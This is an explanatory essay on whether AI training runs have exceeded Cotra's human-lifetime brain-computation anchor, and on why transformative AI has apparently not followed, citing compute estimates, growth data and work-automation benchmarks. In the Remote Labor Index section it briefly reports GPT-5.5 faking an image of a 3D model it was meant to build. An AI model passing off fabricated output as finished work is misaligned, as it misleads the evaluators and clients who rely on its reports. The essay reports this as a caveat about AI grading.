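# AI Training Runs Larger Than a Human Lifetime of Brain Computation, and the Absence of Transformative AI

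## The lifetime anchor and how its figure is reached

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated that a human brain performs roughly 1e24 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) between birth and about age 32. She considered the possibility that training an AI system able to transform the world economy would take a comparable amount of computation, with some allowance for inefficiency. Companies have since trained models with several hundred times that 1e24 figure, and no such transformation has followed. How far this counts against her argument depends on which parts of it were estimates about brains and which were guesses about machines.

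### FLOP and training compute

These comparisons measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A count of FLOP measures total computation, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by giving it examples, comparing its output with the right answer and adjusting the parameters to bring the next output closer. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

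For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple rule gives the total:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

The six has two parts. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, or another 4 FLOP. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3.15e23 FLOP, a little under a third of 1e24.

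Training a model takes far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more.

### What the 2020 report set out to forecast

Earlier forecasts based on biology were weakest in how they handled this gap between running and training. The forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had relied heavily on the date when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that such forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, and that they underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program once the hardware existed. Her own report tried to estimate how much computation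 that search would take.

Cotra wrote the report as a working draft for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon it should prepare for advanced AI. It was worried about transformative AI, which it had defined as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra measured such a transition by economic growth. The world economy, which doubles about every 25 years, would double about every two and a half under transformative AI. Annual growth would rise from about 3% to about 30%, though Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* gives her threshold a little more loosely, as 20–30%.

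The definition specifies the software's effects on the world, but not its internal design, whether it is one program or many, or whether it matches people at everything. To get a quantity she could forecast, Cotra narrowed it to a "transformative model", a single trained model that would produce growth of that kind if firms ran many copies of it throughout the economy. She considered it sufficient for the model to act as a virtual worker that could do anything a person can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thought a slightly less capable model might also be enough.

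The report then estimated when a developer could afford the computation to train such a model. Cotra used this date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, but told Filan that it could be too late or too early. A collection of specialised systems might transform the economy before any single model could, or a shortage of suitable data or training environments might delay a transformative model even after the computation became affordable. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, summarised the result as a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

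### From synapses to 1e24 FLOP

The lifetime figure is the product of two numbers, a rate for the brain and a length of time:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

The second number, a billion seconds, is a little under 32 years, which Cotra took as the time an intelligent person needs to grow from infancy to peak productivity. The exact choice of period hardly matters. Counting only to age 18 gives about 5.7e23 FLOP, less than a factor of two lower, and counting from conception makes no material difference either.

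The rate for the brain is much harder to estimate. The figure comes from Cotra's colleague Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. He compared several methods and gave most weight to one that estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Cotra summarized the argument for Filan. Signals pass between brain cells at junctions called synapses, of which the brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15. Each synapse passes a signal about once a second, and reproducing the effect of one signal takes perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP. Multiplying these gives about 1e15 FLOP/s.

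An obvious objection is that this leaves out whatever happens inside the cells. Cotra replied that the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so processing within a neuron would dominate the total only if it took over a thousand times as much computation as a signal at a synapse. She acknowledged that many people find this too simple for an organ as poorly understood as the brain, and the complaint does have some merit. Neurons also communicate through diffusing chemicals, direct electrical contacts and perhaps electric fields, and cells other than neurons may take part. Carlsmith points out that biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

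He therefore considered a wide range of estimates plausible, from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thought 1e15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 1e21. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* recounts that the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated 1e21 FLOP/s and regarded even that as too low. Any error in this rate changes the lifetime figure by the same factor. At 1e13 FLOP/s the lifetime figure is 1e22 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3. At 1e17 it is 1e26, and at Dettmers's rate it is 1e30.

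Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software and enough memory and bandwidth. The estimate does not assume that the brain carries out anything resembling a FLOP, and Carlsmith stressed that the right software might be very hard to create. At the estimated speed, a computer would perform 1e24 FLOP in 32 years. Hardware available in 2020 could already perform that many operations much faster. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, had a capacity of about 4e17 FLOP/s and would have needed about a month at full use.

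### From the figure to a hypothesis

Using the brain's lifetime computation to forecast AI requires a further assumption, which Cotra called the Lifetime Anchor hypothesis. It holds that researchers' methods are about as efficient as human learning, to within a fairly modest constant factor, so estimates of the computation needed for training should start from the lifetime figure. Cotra told Filan that the underlying idea was to write down the algorithm by which a baby develops. A program that learned as a baby does could acquire the content of an adult mind from experience, without anyone programming it in by hand.

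The constant factor is an inefficiency factor, the number of times more computation an artificial learner needs than a brain to reach the same ability. Cotra had four reasons for making it large:

- Models already needed far more experience than people get: at human reading speed GPT-3's training text comes to about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience.
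- A larger model costs more twice over, because it does more work on each example and also needs more examples, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times the training compute.
- Training a mind resembles manufacturing an object more than operating one, and a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano had found human technologies about 3 to 5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) worse than their natural counterparts in manufacturing cost, against about 1 to 3 in energy use.
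- Babies may be born with a head start from evolution, such as a feel for faces, language or the movement of objects, which researchers would need extra computation to reproduce.

None of these yields a number, and Cotra said that she settled on a median of about 3 orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily". With that factor included, the central estimate is

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds × 1,000 = 1e27 FLOP

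This is the median of a wide distribution. She gave the inefficiency factor a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude and a long tail towards higher values, so a requirement of 1e31 FLOP would be unsurprising even under the hypothesis. A training run of 1e24 FLOP equals the lifetime figure but is only a thousandth of this median, the amount at which the hypothesis gives a 50% chance of success. After she discounted amounts of compute that companies could already afford, the median rose to about 1e28 FLOP.

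Cotra also thought the hypothesis was probably wrong. She gave it a weight of about 5%, meaning a 5% probability that its distribution was roughly right about the minimum training compute needed for a transformative model. One reason was that a transformative model this cheap would have been an enormous bargain that every well-funded company had overlooked. Another was that machine learning models consistently needed many more examples than a person does to learn a similar skill.

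A rough calculation with Cotra's numbers illustrates the second point. Suppose a transformative model has 1e15 parameters and uses 1e16 FLOP to process as much experience as a person takes in during one second. A training run of 1e27 FLOP then covers 1e11 seconds of experience, or one second for every 10,000 parameters. GPT-3 trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. For the hypothesis to hold with a model of that size, researchers would have had to reduce data requirements far below the existing trend within a few years, and Cotra knew of no plausible way to do it.

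Alternatively, a far smaller model might be enough, using perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per second of experience and trained on a task that gave it feedback every few seconds. She considered this unlikely too, since it would mean that human designs were already much more efficient than the brain. Not everyone agreed with such a low weight. She told Filan that most of the criticism she had received by 2021 was about how she had divided her confidence among the anchors. Some critics thought a lifetime's worth of computation would be enough, while others doubted that anything less than evolution's would be.

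### The other anchors and the 2020 baseline

Cotra gave most of the remaining 95% of the weight to five other anchors. Three are neural network anchors, which together received 65%. They assume a model that runs on about ten times the brain's FLOP/s, and they differ in how long the model has to act before it can learn whether it did well, which ranges from seconds to years. Their medians are about 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38 FLOP. The genome anchor, which received 10%, assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes and has a median of about 3e33 FLOP. The evolution anchor, which also received 10%, adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons and has a median of about 1e41 FLOP. The last 10% covered the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

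The lifetime hypothesis thus had little influence on the report's main forecast. Cotra told Filan that when she kept only the three neural network anchors and weighted them equally, the result was much the same. The lifetime hypothesis mattered more for the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years, because it was the only anchor with a median anywhere near the budgets of the time.

These requirements are all for the algorithms and architectures of 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation a developer would need using that year's methods and any others that researchers could work out in roughly two to five years of trying. As algorithms improve, an ability that takes 1e27 FLOP with one year's methods will take less with a later year's. Cotra expected that the requirement for future years might fall even below 1e23 FLOP.

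A later training run is therefore hard to compare with her numbers by raw FLOP alone. The usual correction is to use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year, here 2020. For instance, if algorithms had become ten times as efficient by the time of a later run, 1e26 FLOP would count as 1e27, the median of the lifetime hypothesis. The lifetime figure needs no such correction because it describes a brain's computation, which better algorithms don't change.

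## When training runs passed the human lifetime figure

Whether AI training has passed the human lifetime figure, and when, depends on the comparison. There are four reasonable ones:

- Raw FLOP against 1e24, the central estimate for one brain. Developers passed this in October 2021 or in 2022, depending on how one counts the first candidate.
- Raw FLOP against the plausible range for one brain, 1e22 to 1e26. Developers passed the low end by 2017 and the high end by February 2025.
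- Raw FLOP against 1e27, the median of the lifetime hypothesis once it includes Cotra's inefficiency factor of 1,000. No run with a public estimate has passed this, though the largest is within a factor of two.
- Effective compute against 1e27, which gives later runs credit for better algorithms. The date is somewhere between March 2023 and February 2025 for most assumed rates of improvement.

### Raw FLOP against 1e24

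Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a public database of more than 3,000 AI models. Its methods guide, *Estimation*, defines three confidence ratings. An estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value if it is rated "confident", a factor of 10 if "likely" and a factor of about 31 if "speculative". The dates are publication dates, and training may have ended months earlier.

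| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Multiple of 1e24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | about 1e23 | rough figure | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1e23 | parameters and tokens public | 0.3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 1.17e24 or 8.6e23 | two conflicting figures | 1.2 or 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | speculative | 21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | speculative | 50 |
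| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | confident | 38 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | confident | 460 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 | approximate | 500 |

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that the first models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP were DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. In 2017, they used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Language models first reached that scale in 2020.

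The earliest entry above 1e24 FLOP in Epoch's table *Compute-intensive models* is Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and NVIDIA announced on 11 October 2021. The table lists 1.17e24 FLOP for it, but the notes to the entry also give a figure of 9,938 petaflop-days, which is only 8.6e23 FLOP (a petaflop-day is 1e15 FLOP/s sustained for a day). NVIDIA's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* supports the lower figure. It reports 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, and 6 × parameters × tokens is also 8.6e23.

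The next candidate is Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from December 2021, at 1.04e24 FLOP. That is barely above 1e24, and it depends on a token count that the database's compilers inferred from the size of the training text in terabytes. Google's PaLM, at 2.5e24 FLOP in 2022, is a clear case, since Google confirmed the number. A cautious date for passing 1e24 is therefore 2022. If a human life is counted only to age 18, or 5.7e23 FLOP, the date is October 2021 on either figure for Megatron-Turing's training compute.

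Training runs of 1e24 FLOP have since become ordinary. Mistral Small 3, a fairly small language model released in January 2025 with 24 billion parameters, took about 1.15e24. ESM3, which generates proteins, took 1.07e24, and Meta's video generator Movie Gen took 1.65e24. ESM3 and Movie Gen learned little of what a person learns in 32 years, so using this much compute is not by itself evidence of general ability.

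Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is consistent with this, at about 1,600x in five years, or 4.4x a year. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues projected that the largest models would exceed 1e26 FLOP that year if growth continued at 4x a year. Grok-3 passed that threshold in February 2025, a couple of months later than projected.

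People outside the AI companies don't know how large the newest training runs are. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and its list of models above 1e25 FLOP has no models from 2026.

### How Epoch estimates undisclosed runs

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch's staff estimate the number of training operations as 6 × parameters × tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so only those parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3e24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would have given 6e25.

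The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. For large runs it is usually 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The chief executive of 01.AI, a Chinese developer, wrote that his company had trained its model Yi-Lightning for a month on 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. An H100's peak speed is about 1e15 FLOP/s, so at 30% utilisation that month of training comes to about 1.6e24 FLOP, or about one and a half human lifetimes of brain computation on the central estimate. At the rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumes for 2024, it would have cost roughly $2–4 million.

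Counting operations and counting chip-hours can give quite different estimates of the same model's training compute. For Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, counting operations gives 7.2e23 FLOP, which is below the lifetime figure, while counting chip-hours gives 2.1e24 FLOP, about twice that figure. *Compute-intensive models* lists the geometric mean of the two, 1.2e24 FLOP.

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its training hardware, as is the case for many, Epoch AI's researchers may estimate its training compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). For each benchmark, they fit a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known, and read off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Their estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute was already known, leaving each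 one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest listed error was for DeepSeek-V2, estimated at 4.6e24 FLOP against a true figure of 1.0e24.

This method is less reliable for newer models. As algorithms improve, a model can reach the same score with less training compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate a newer model's compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are even harder to estimate because their scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. Epoch's researchers therefore did not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is probably one reason public estimates have become scarce.

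The estimate of 2.1e25 for GPT-4 is uncertain. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training time, so the estimate depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the duration. Its calculated 90% interval runs from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25, or 8 to 44 lifetimes. The "speculative" rating would allow a wider range, but a rating describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so it can exaggerate the doubt about compute. The estimate for Grok-3 is firmer because it draws on xAI's statements that the company used a cluster of 100,000 H100s and about 15 times as much compute as for Grok-2.

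#### The conflicting figures for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI's publications imply two very different figures for its training compute. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4e25 FLOP. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, the smallest cluster and shortest run give about 1.1e26 FLOP, while the largest and longest give about 4.9e26. The smallest cluster and shortest run would match the listed 6.4e25 if utilisation were about 21%.

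The hardware-based figure looks more plausible. The list groups GPT-4.5 with models whose compute Epoch's researchers inferred from benchmark scores, a method that underestimates the compute of a model that performs poorly for its size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-4.5's release as widely seen as disappointing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also estimates that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. That would be odd if Grok 4 had used eight times as much compute. The choice of figure doesn't change the date when developers passed 1e24, but it matters for the higher thresholds.

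### Raw FLOP against the range for one brain

Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed implies that a human lifetime of brain computation is between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP. Training the AlphaGo programs of 2017 took more than ten times the low end of that range.

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, exceeded 1e26, the high end of the human lifetime range. The estimate of its training compute, 4.6e26, is rated accurate to within a factor of 3, and even a third of it is about 1.5e26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may have passed 1e26 some months earlier, if the hardware-based figure is right, because Epoch AI thinks its training probably ended in September 2024. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 1e26 by 2030.

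At least one training run has matched a lifetime of brain computation, unless the brain computes at a rate above Carlsmith's plausible range, as Dettmers estimates. His estimate implies 1e30 FLOP over a lifetime, about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. At 5x a year, the largest runs would take nearly five more years to grow by that much.

### Raw FLOP against 1e27

Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is about half of 1e27, the amount at which Cotra's hypothesis gives even odds of success. The gap is small compared with the errors in these estimates. Grok-3's "confident" rating alone means the true value could be as high as 1.4e27 FLOP.

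OpenAI might have reached this threshold in 2025 if it had kept scaling at its earlier pace. Each main GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), according to Transformer. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to better returns from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem-solver. Methods developed around September 2024 let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. But these methods required a lot of experimentation, which was slower and more expensive on a very large model, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon.

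The hardware for a run of 1e27 FLOP now exists. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could perform 1e27 FLOP in about seven weeks. If the largest training run had kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5e27 FLOP by mid-2026. Some company may well have passed 1e27 already without announcing it, but a data centre's capacity is no evidence of how its owner used it.

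RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Developers' statements will settle the question or, if there are none, Epoch's estimates will. If companies disclose nothing and outside estimates remain unavailable, the date when raw compute passed 1e27 FLOP may be known only roughly, and some time afterwards.

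### What training compute includes

All of these numbers describe the final training run, which produced the released model. They leave out failed runs, smaller experiments to test ideas and models that the company never released. Denain and Wu (2026) showed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that this omitted work takes up most of developers' research and development compute spending. They compared the estimated cost of the final runs with reported spending for OpenAI and stock-exchange filings for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

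The total compute used to develop a model is likely several times its training compute, but multiplying by ten would overstate it. Denain and Wu measured dollars, and experiments get fewer FLOP per dollar than a final run because chips sit idle between jobs or during debugging. If xAI divided its spending as OpenAI did, and its experiments were half as efficient as its final run, the total for Grok 4 would be nearly 3e27 FLOP. The comparison with 1e27 should use training compute alone, since Cotra's hypothesis concerned the compute needed to train a model, not to discover how to train it.

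Synthetic data is harder to classify. Developers often use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one. The smaller model then benefits from computation done in another run, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the larger model's training. A developer such as DeepSeek or MiniMax might also train on the output of a competitor's model. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. A low figure for training compute can therefore omit a good deal of computation that another company paid for.

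Reinforcement learning counts toward a model's training compute, at least in principle. It is a form of post-training in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Compute-intensive models* gives 5.17e24 FLOP for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Of this, 4.56e24 went into its base model, DeepSeek-V3, and 6.1e23, or about 12%, went into the later stages that made it a reasoning model, which the database also lists separately. The amount is much less certain for OpenAI's early reasoning models, for which Epoch AI assumed anything from 1% to 30% of the base model's compute.

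Post-training compute has grown quickly. Until the new methods of 2024, pre-training typically took about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Epoch AI cites one estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would catch up with pre-training in eight months. This growth makes total compute harder to estimate from outside. A model spends much of reinforcement learning producing answers, and Denain and Wu assume that chips run at much lower utilisation during this work than in pre-training. An estimate based on the number of chips and days, with the usual 30–50% utilisation, may therefore be too high for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning.

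### Effective compute against 1e27

Cotra's 1e27 assumes roughly the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison with later runs uses effective compute. If algorithms improve at a steady yearly rate, the correction is:

effective compute = training compute × (yearly gain)^(years since 2020)

A yearly gain of 3x means the training compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year. Epoch AI's central estimate is 3x, with an interval of 2x to 6x. The table below applies four rates to Grok 4, which came out about five years after GPT-3. The 1.3x in the first row is deliberately slow. The last column measures time from mid-2020 and covers only the runs listed earlier.

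| Yearly gain | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in effective FLOP | First listed run past 1e27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 3.7 | 1.9e27 | Grok-3, February 2025 |
| 2x | 32 | 1.6e28 | Grok-3, February 2025 |
| 3x | 243 | 1.2e29 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 |
| 6x | 7,776 | 3.9e30 | GPT-4, March 2023 |

Grok 4 passes 1e27 at all of these rates, since it needs only a factor of 2, which takes a gain of 15% a year. Reaching Cotra's adjusted median of 1e28 requires only about 1.8x a year. The date when a model first passed 1e27 is less certain. At 3x a year, Gemini 1.0 Ultra had about 2.3e27 effective FLOP, but its raw figure of 5e25 is speculative, and an overestimate by a factor of 2.5 would put it below 1e27. Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute Meta disclosed, had reached 3.4e27 at the same rate by July 2024.

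This calculation counts some progress twice. Cotra's 1e27 requirement for 2020 allowed for any methods that researchers could work out in roughly two to five years of trying, so it already includes some of the progress since 2020 that the multiplier adds. If her figure covers the first two years of gains, only three years at 3x a year apply to Grok 4, a factor of 27, which gives it about 1.4e28 effective FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra then falls short of 1e27, and Grok-3 becomes the first model to pass it, in February 2025. If her figure covers all five years, no multiplier applies to Grok 4, and its 5e26 FLOP is half the requirement. Effective compute has probably passed 1e27, but this is less certain than the table suggests.

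### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by collecting published models, with their dates, training compute and performance, and fitting a statistical model that separates the effect of more compute from the effect of a later date. The effect of a later date is their estimate of algorithmic progress. It includes better network designs and training methods, and usually better data. An ideal experiment would train models with the methods of different years, at many sizes, and compare how much compute each needed for the same result, but this is very expensive at large scale.

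Such a study cannot use compute figures estimated from benchmark scores, because its results would then reflect the assumptions behind those estimates. Epoch AI warns against this. Leaving these figures out excludes many of the most capable models, because their developers publish nothing else from which to estimate compute.

Estimates of progress also depend on how performance is measured. Older estimates relied largely on how well models predict text, which changes smoothly and is easy to compare across years. Ho and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into a single scale of ability and found somewhat faster progress. Benchmarks can capture improvements from post-training that barely affect text prediction. The methods behind reasoning models are a large example, if they cut the necessary pre-training by a factor of ten. Epoch AI treats that factor as rough and notes that it depends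 on the benchmark.

The highest estimate, about 60x a year, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025. It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a leading model first reaches it. Later developers know that the result is possible and roughly how to get it, and they can train on the leading model's output. The rate is therefore useful for predicting when smaller companies will match today's best models, but poorly suited to scaling up the compute of the largest runs, whose developers have nobody to copy. Another good reason not to use it this way is that, over five years, it would give Grok 4 about 4e35 effective FLOP, which is above the medians of two of Cotra's three neural network anchors.

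Gundlach and co-authors, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), give reason to consider much lower rates. An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000, or about 2.5x a year. Gundlach and co-authors tested some innovations in small models and surveyed published results for others, but could account for a factor of less than 100, or at most about 1.5x a year. Much of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the type behind current language models. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so it is small in small models and very large in frontier models.

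This matters for any calculation that starts in 2020, because GPT-3 was already a transformer and the largest single gain in that account came before then. A rate as slow as 1.3x a year is therefore not absurd for pre-training improvements since 2020, but it is probably too low once post-training is included. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow's commentary on GPT-4.5, assumes 4x a year, and most practitioners use numbers closer to that than to either extreme.

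### Whether the gains apply to a transformative model

These rates all come from tests that existing models can take, whereas Cotra's requirement is for a model that can do nearly any remote job as well as a person. Developers may have become hundreds of times more efficient at training models to answer exam questions well without gaining as much efficiency at training models to do a job competently, which requires keeping track of a project for months and learning from mistakes.

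One reason for this doubt is that developers choose training data and post-training problems partly to improve scores on well-known benchmarks, so measured progress will be fastest on skills that resemble the tests. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, as with mathematics problems or code with tests, and much office work can't be checked this way. Rates of improvement can also depend heavily on the task. Epoch AI finds that the cost of using a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level chosen. Those figures also reflect cheaper hardware and lower prices, so they are not rates of algorithmic progress, but they make a single multiplier for all abilities hard to believe.

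The estimate of 3x a year could also be too low. Later methods might represent a much larger gain on tasks that the methods of 2020 could not have learned with any realistic amount of compute. Nobody can measure that gain by comparing two training runs, because the earlier run would never have succeeded. For a transformative model, nobody has completed the later run either, so no one has observed the multiplier needed for the comparison with 1e27.

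## Whether transformative AI has in fact not arrived

By the growth criterion, transformative AI has not arrived and isn't close. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world growth of 3.1% for that year and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025 (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Cotra's threshold is 20–30%, and current growth is close to the rate she took as normal.

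Growth figures are an imperfect measure of AI's effect. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* reported that war in the Middle East raised oil prices and slowed the economy in 2026, while AI investment offset some of the damage. Researchers at Epoch AI calculated in August 2026 that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because they leave out value created by Nvidia, which designs chips that other companies manufacture. But corrections of this size would close little of the gap between current growth and Cotra's threshold, which is at least 17 percentage points.

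Much of AI's current contribution to growth also comes from building AI rather than using it. The IMF raised its forecasts mainly for countries that build AI platforms or supply the hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the models it will run prove useful.

Growth figures settle only part of the question, because the lifetime hypothesis is about training a transformative model, and such a model could exist for years before the figures changed. Researchers have to test models on real work to find out whether one exists.

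### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is the most direct public test of this kind. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include redesigning an engagement ring around a different stone and making an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

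The AI receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as automated if at least two of them think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects (Jones 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

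By July 2026 the best result had risen to 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The later 15.8% matches 38 successes out of all 240. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, singled out its RLI result as a large and important gain.

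Some of the improvement comes from a better test set-up. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project. The 2026 agents could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which is three-quarters of what the median client paid a person. They also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore overstates how much the models alone improved, but the generous set-up gives a better idea of what AI can do now.

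The 15.8% figure is a poor estimate of the share of office work that AI could take over, because the projects aren't a representative sample of remote work. Many involve design, video, audio or 3D modelling, which requires an agent to operate graphical software, and none involve dealing with clients or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. The figure is still evidence against the existence of an all-round virtual worker like the one Cotra described, since a freelancer whose clients rejected more than five out of six projects would not stay in business.

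These results depend heavily on the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, calibrated on older models, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a room it was supposed to have modelled in 3D, and an evaluator could catch this only by opening the 3D file. Other tests of professional work that rely on AI judges may have the same problem.

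### Research work at Epoch AI

For *Can AI automate Epoch?* (October 2026), Hong and Burnham of Epoch AI tried to automate parts of the institute's work. They gave models open-ended tasks taken from that work and graded the results by hand. The models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts, so they could not take over the work as a whole.

Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

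Epoch AI is one small research institute, and its staff set the pass mark themselves. But they know these models very well and would benefit from handing work over to them. If ordinary firms' slowness to adopt new technology were the only obstacle, an organisation like Epoch AI should already have found a model that could do an employee's job.

The result also casts doubt on benchmarks meant to resemble jobs. OpenAI's GDPval consists of realistic tasks from many occupations, which hundreds of experts helped write. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that GDPval, like most other benchmarks, is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a whole job, even though models reached high scores soon after its release.

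### The pace of research at AI companies

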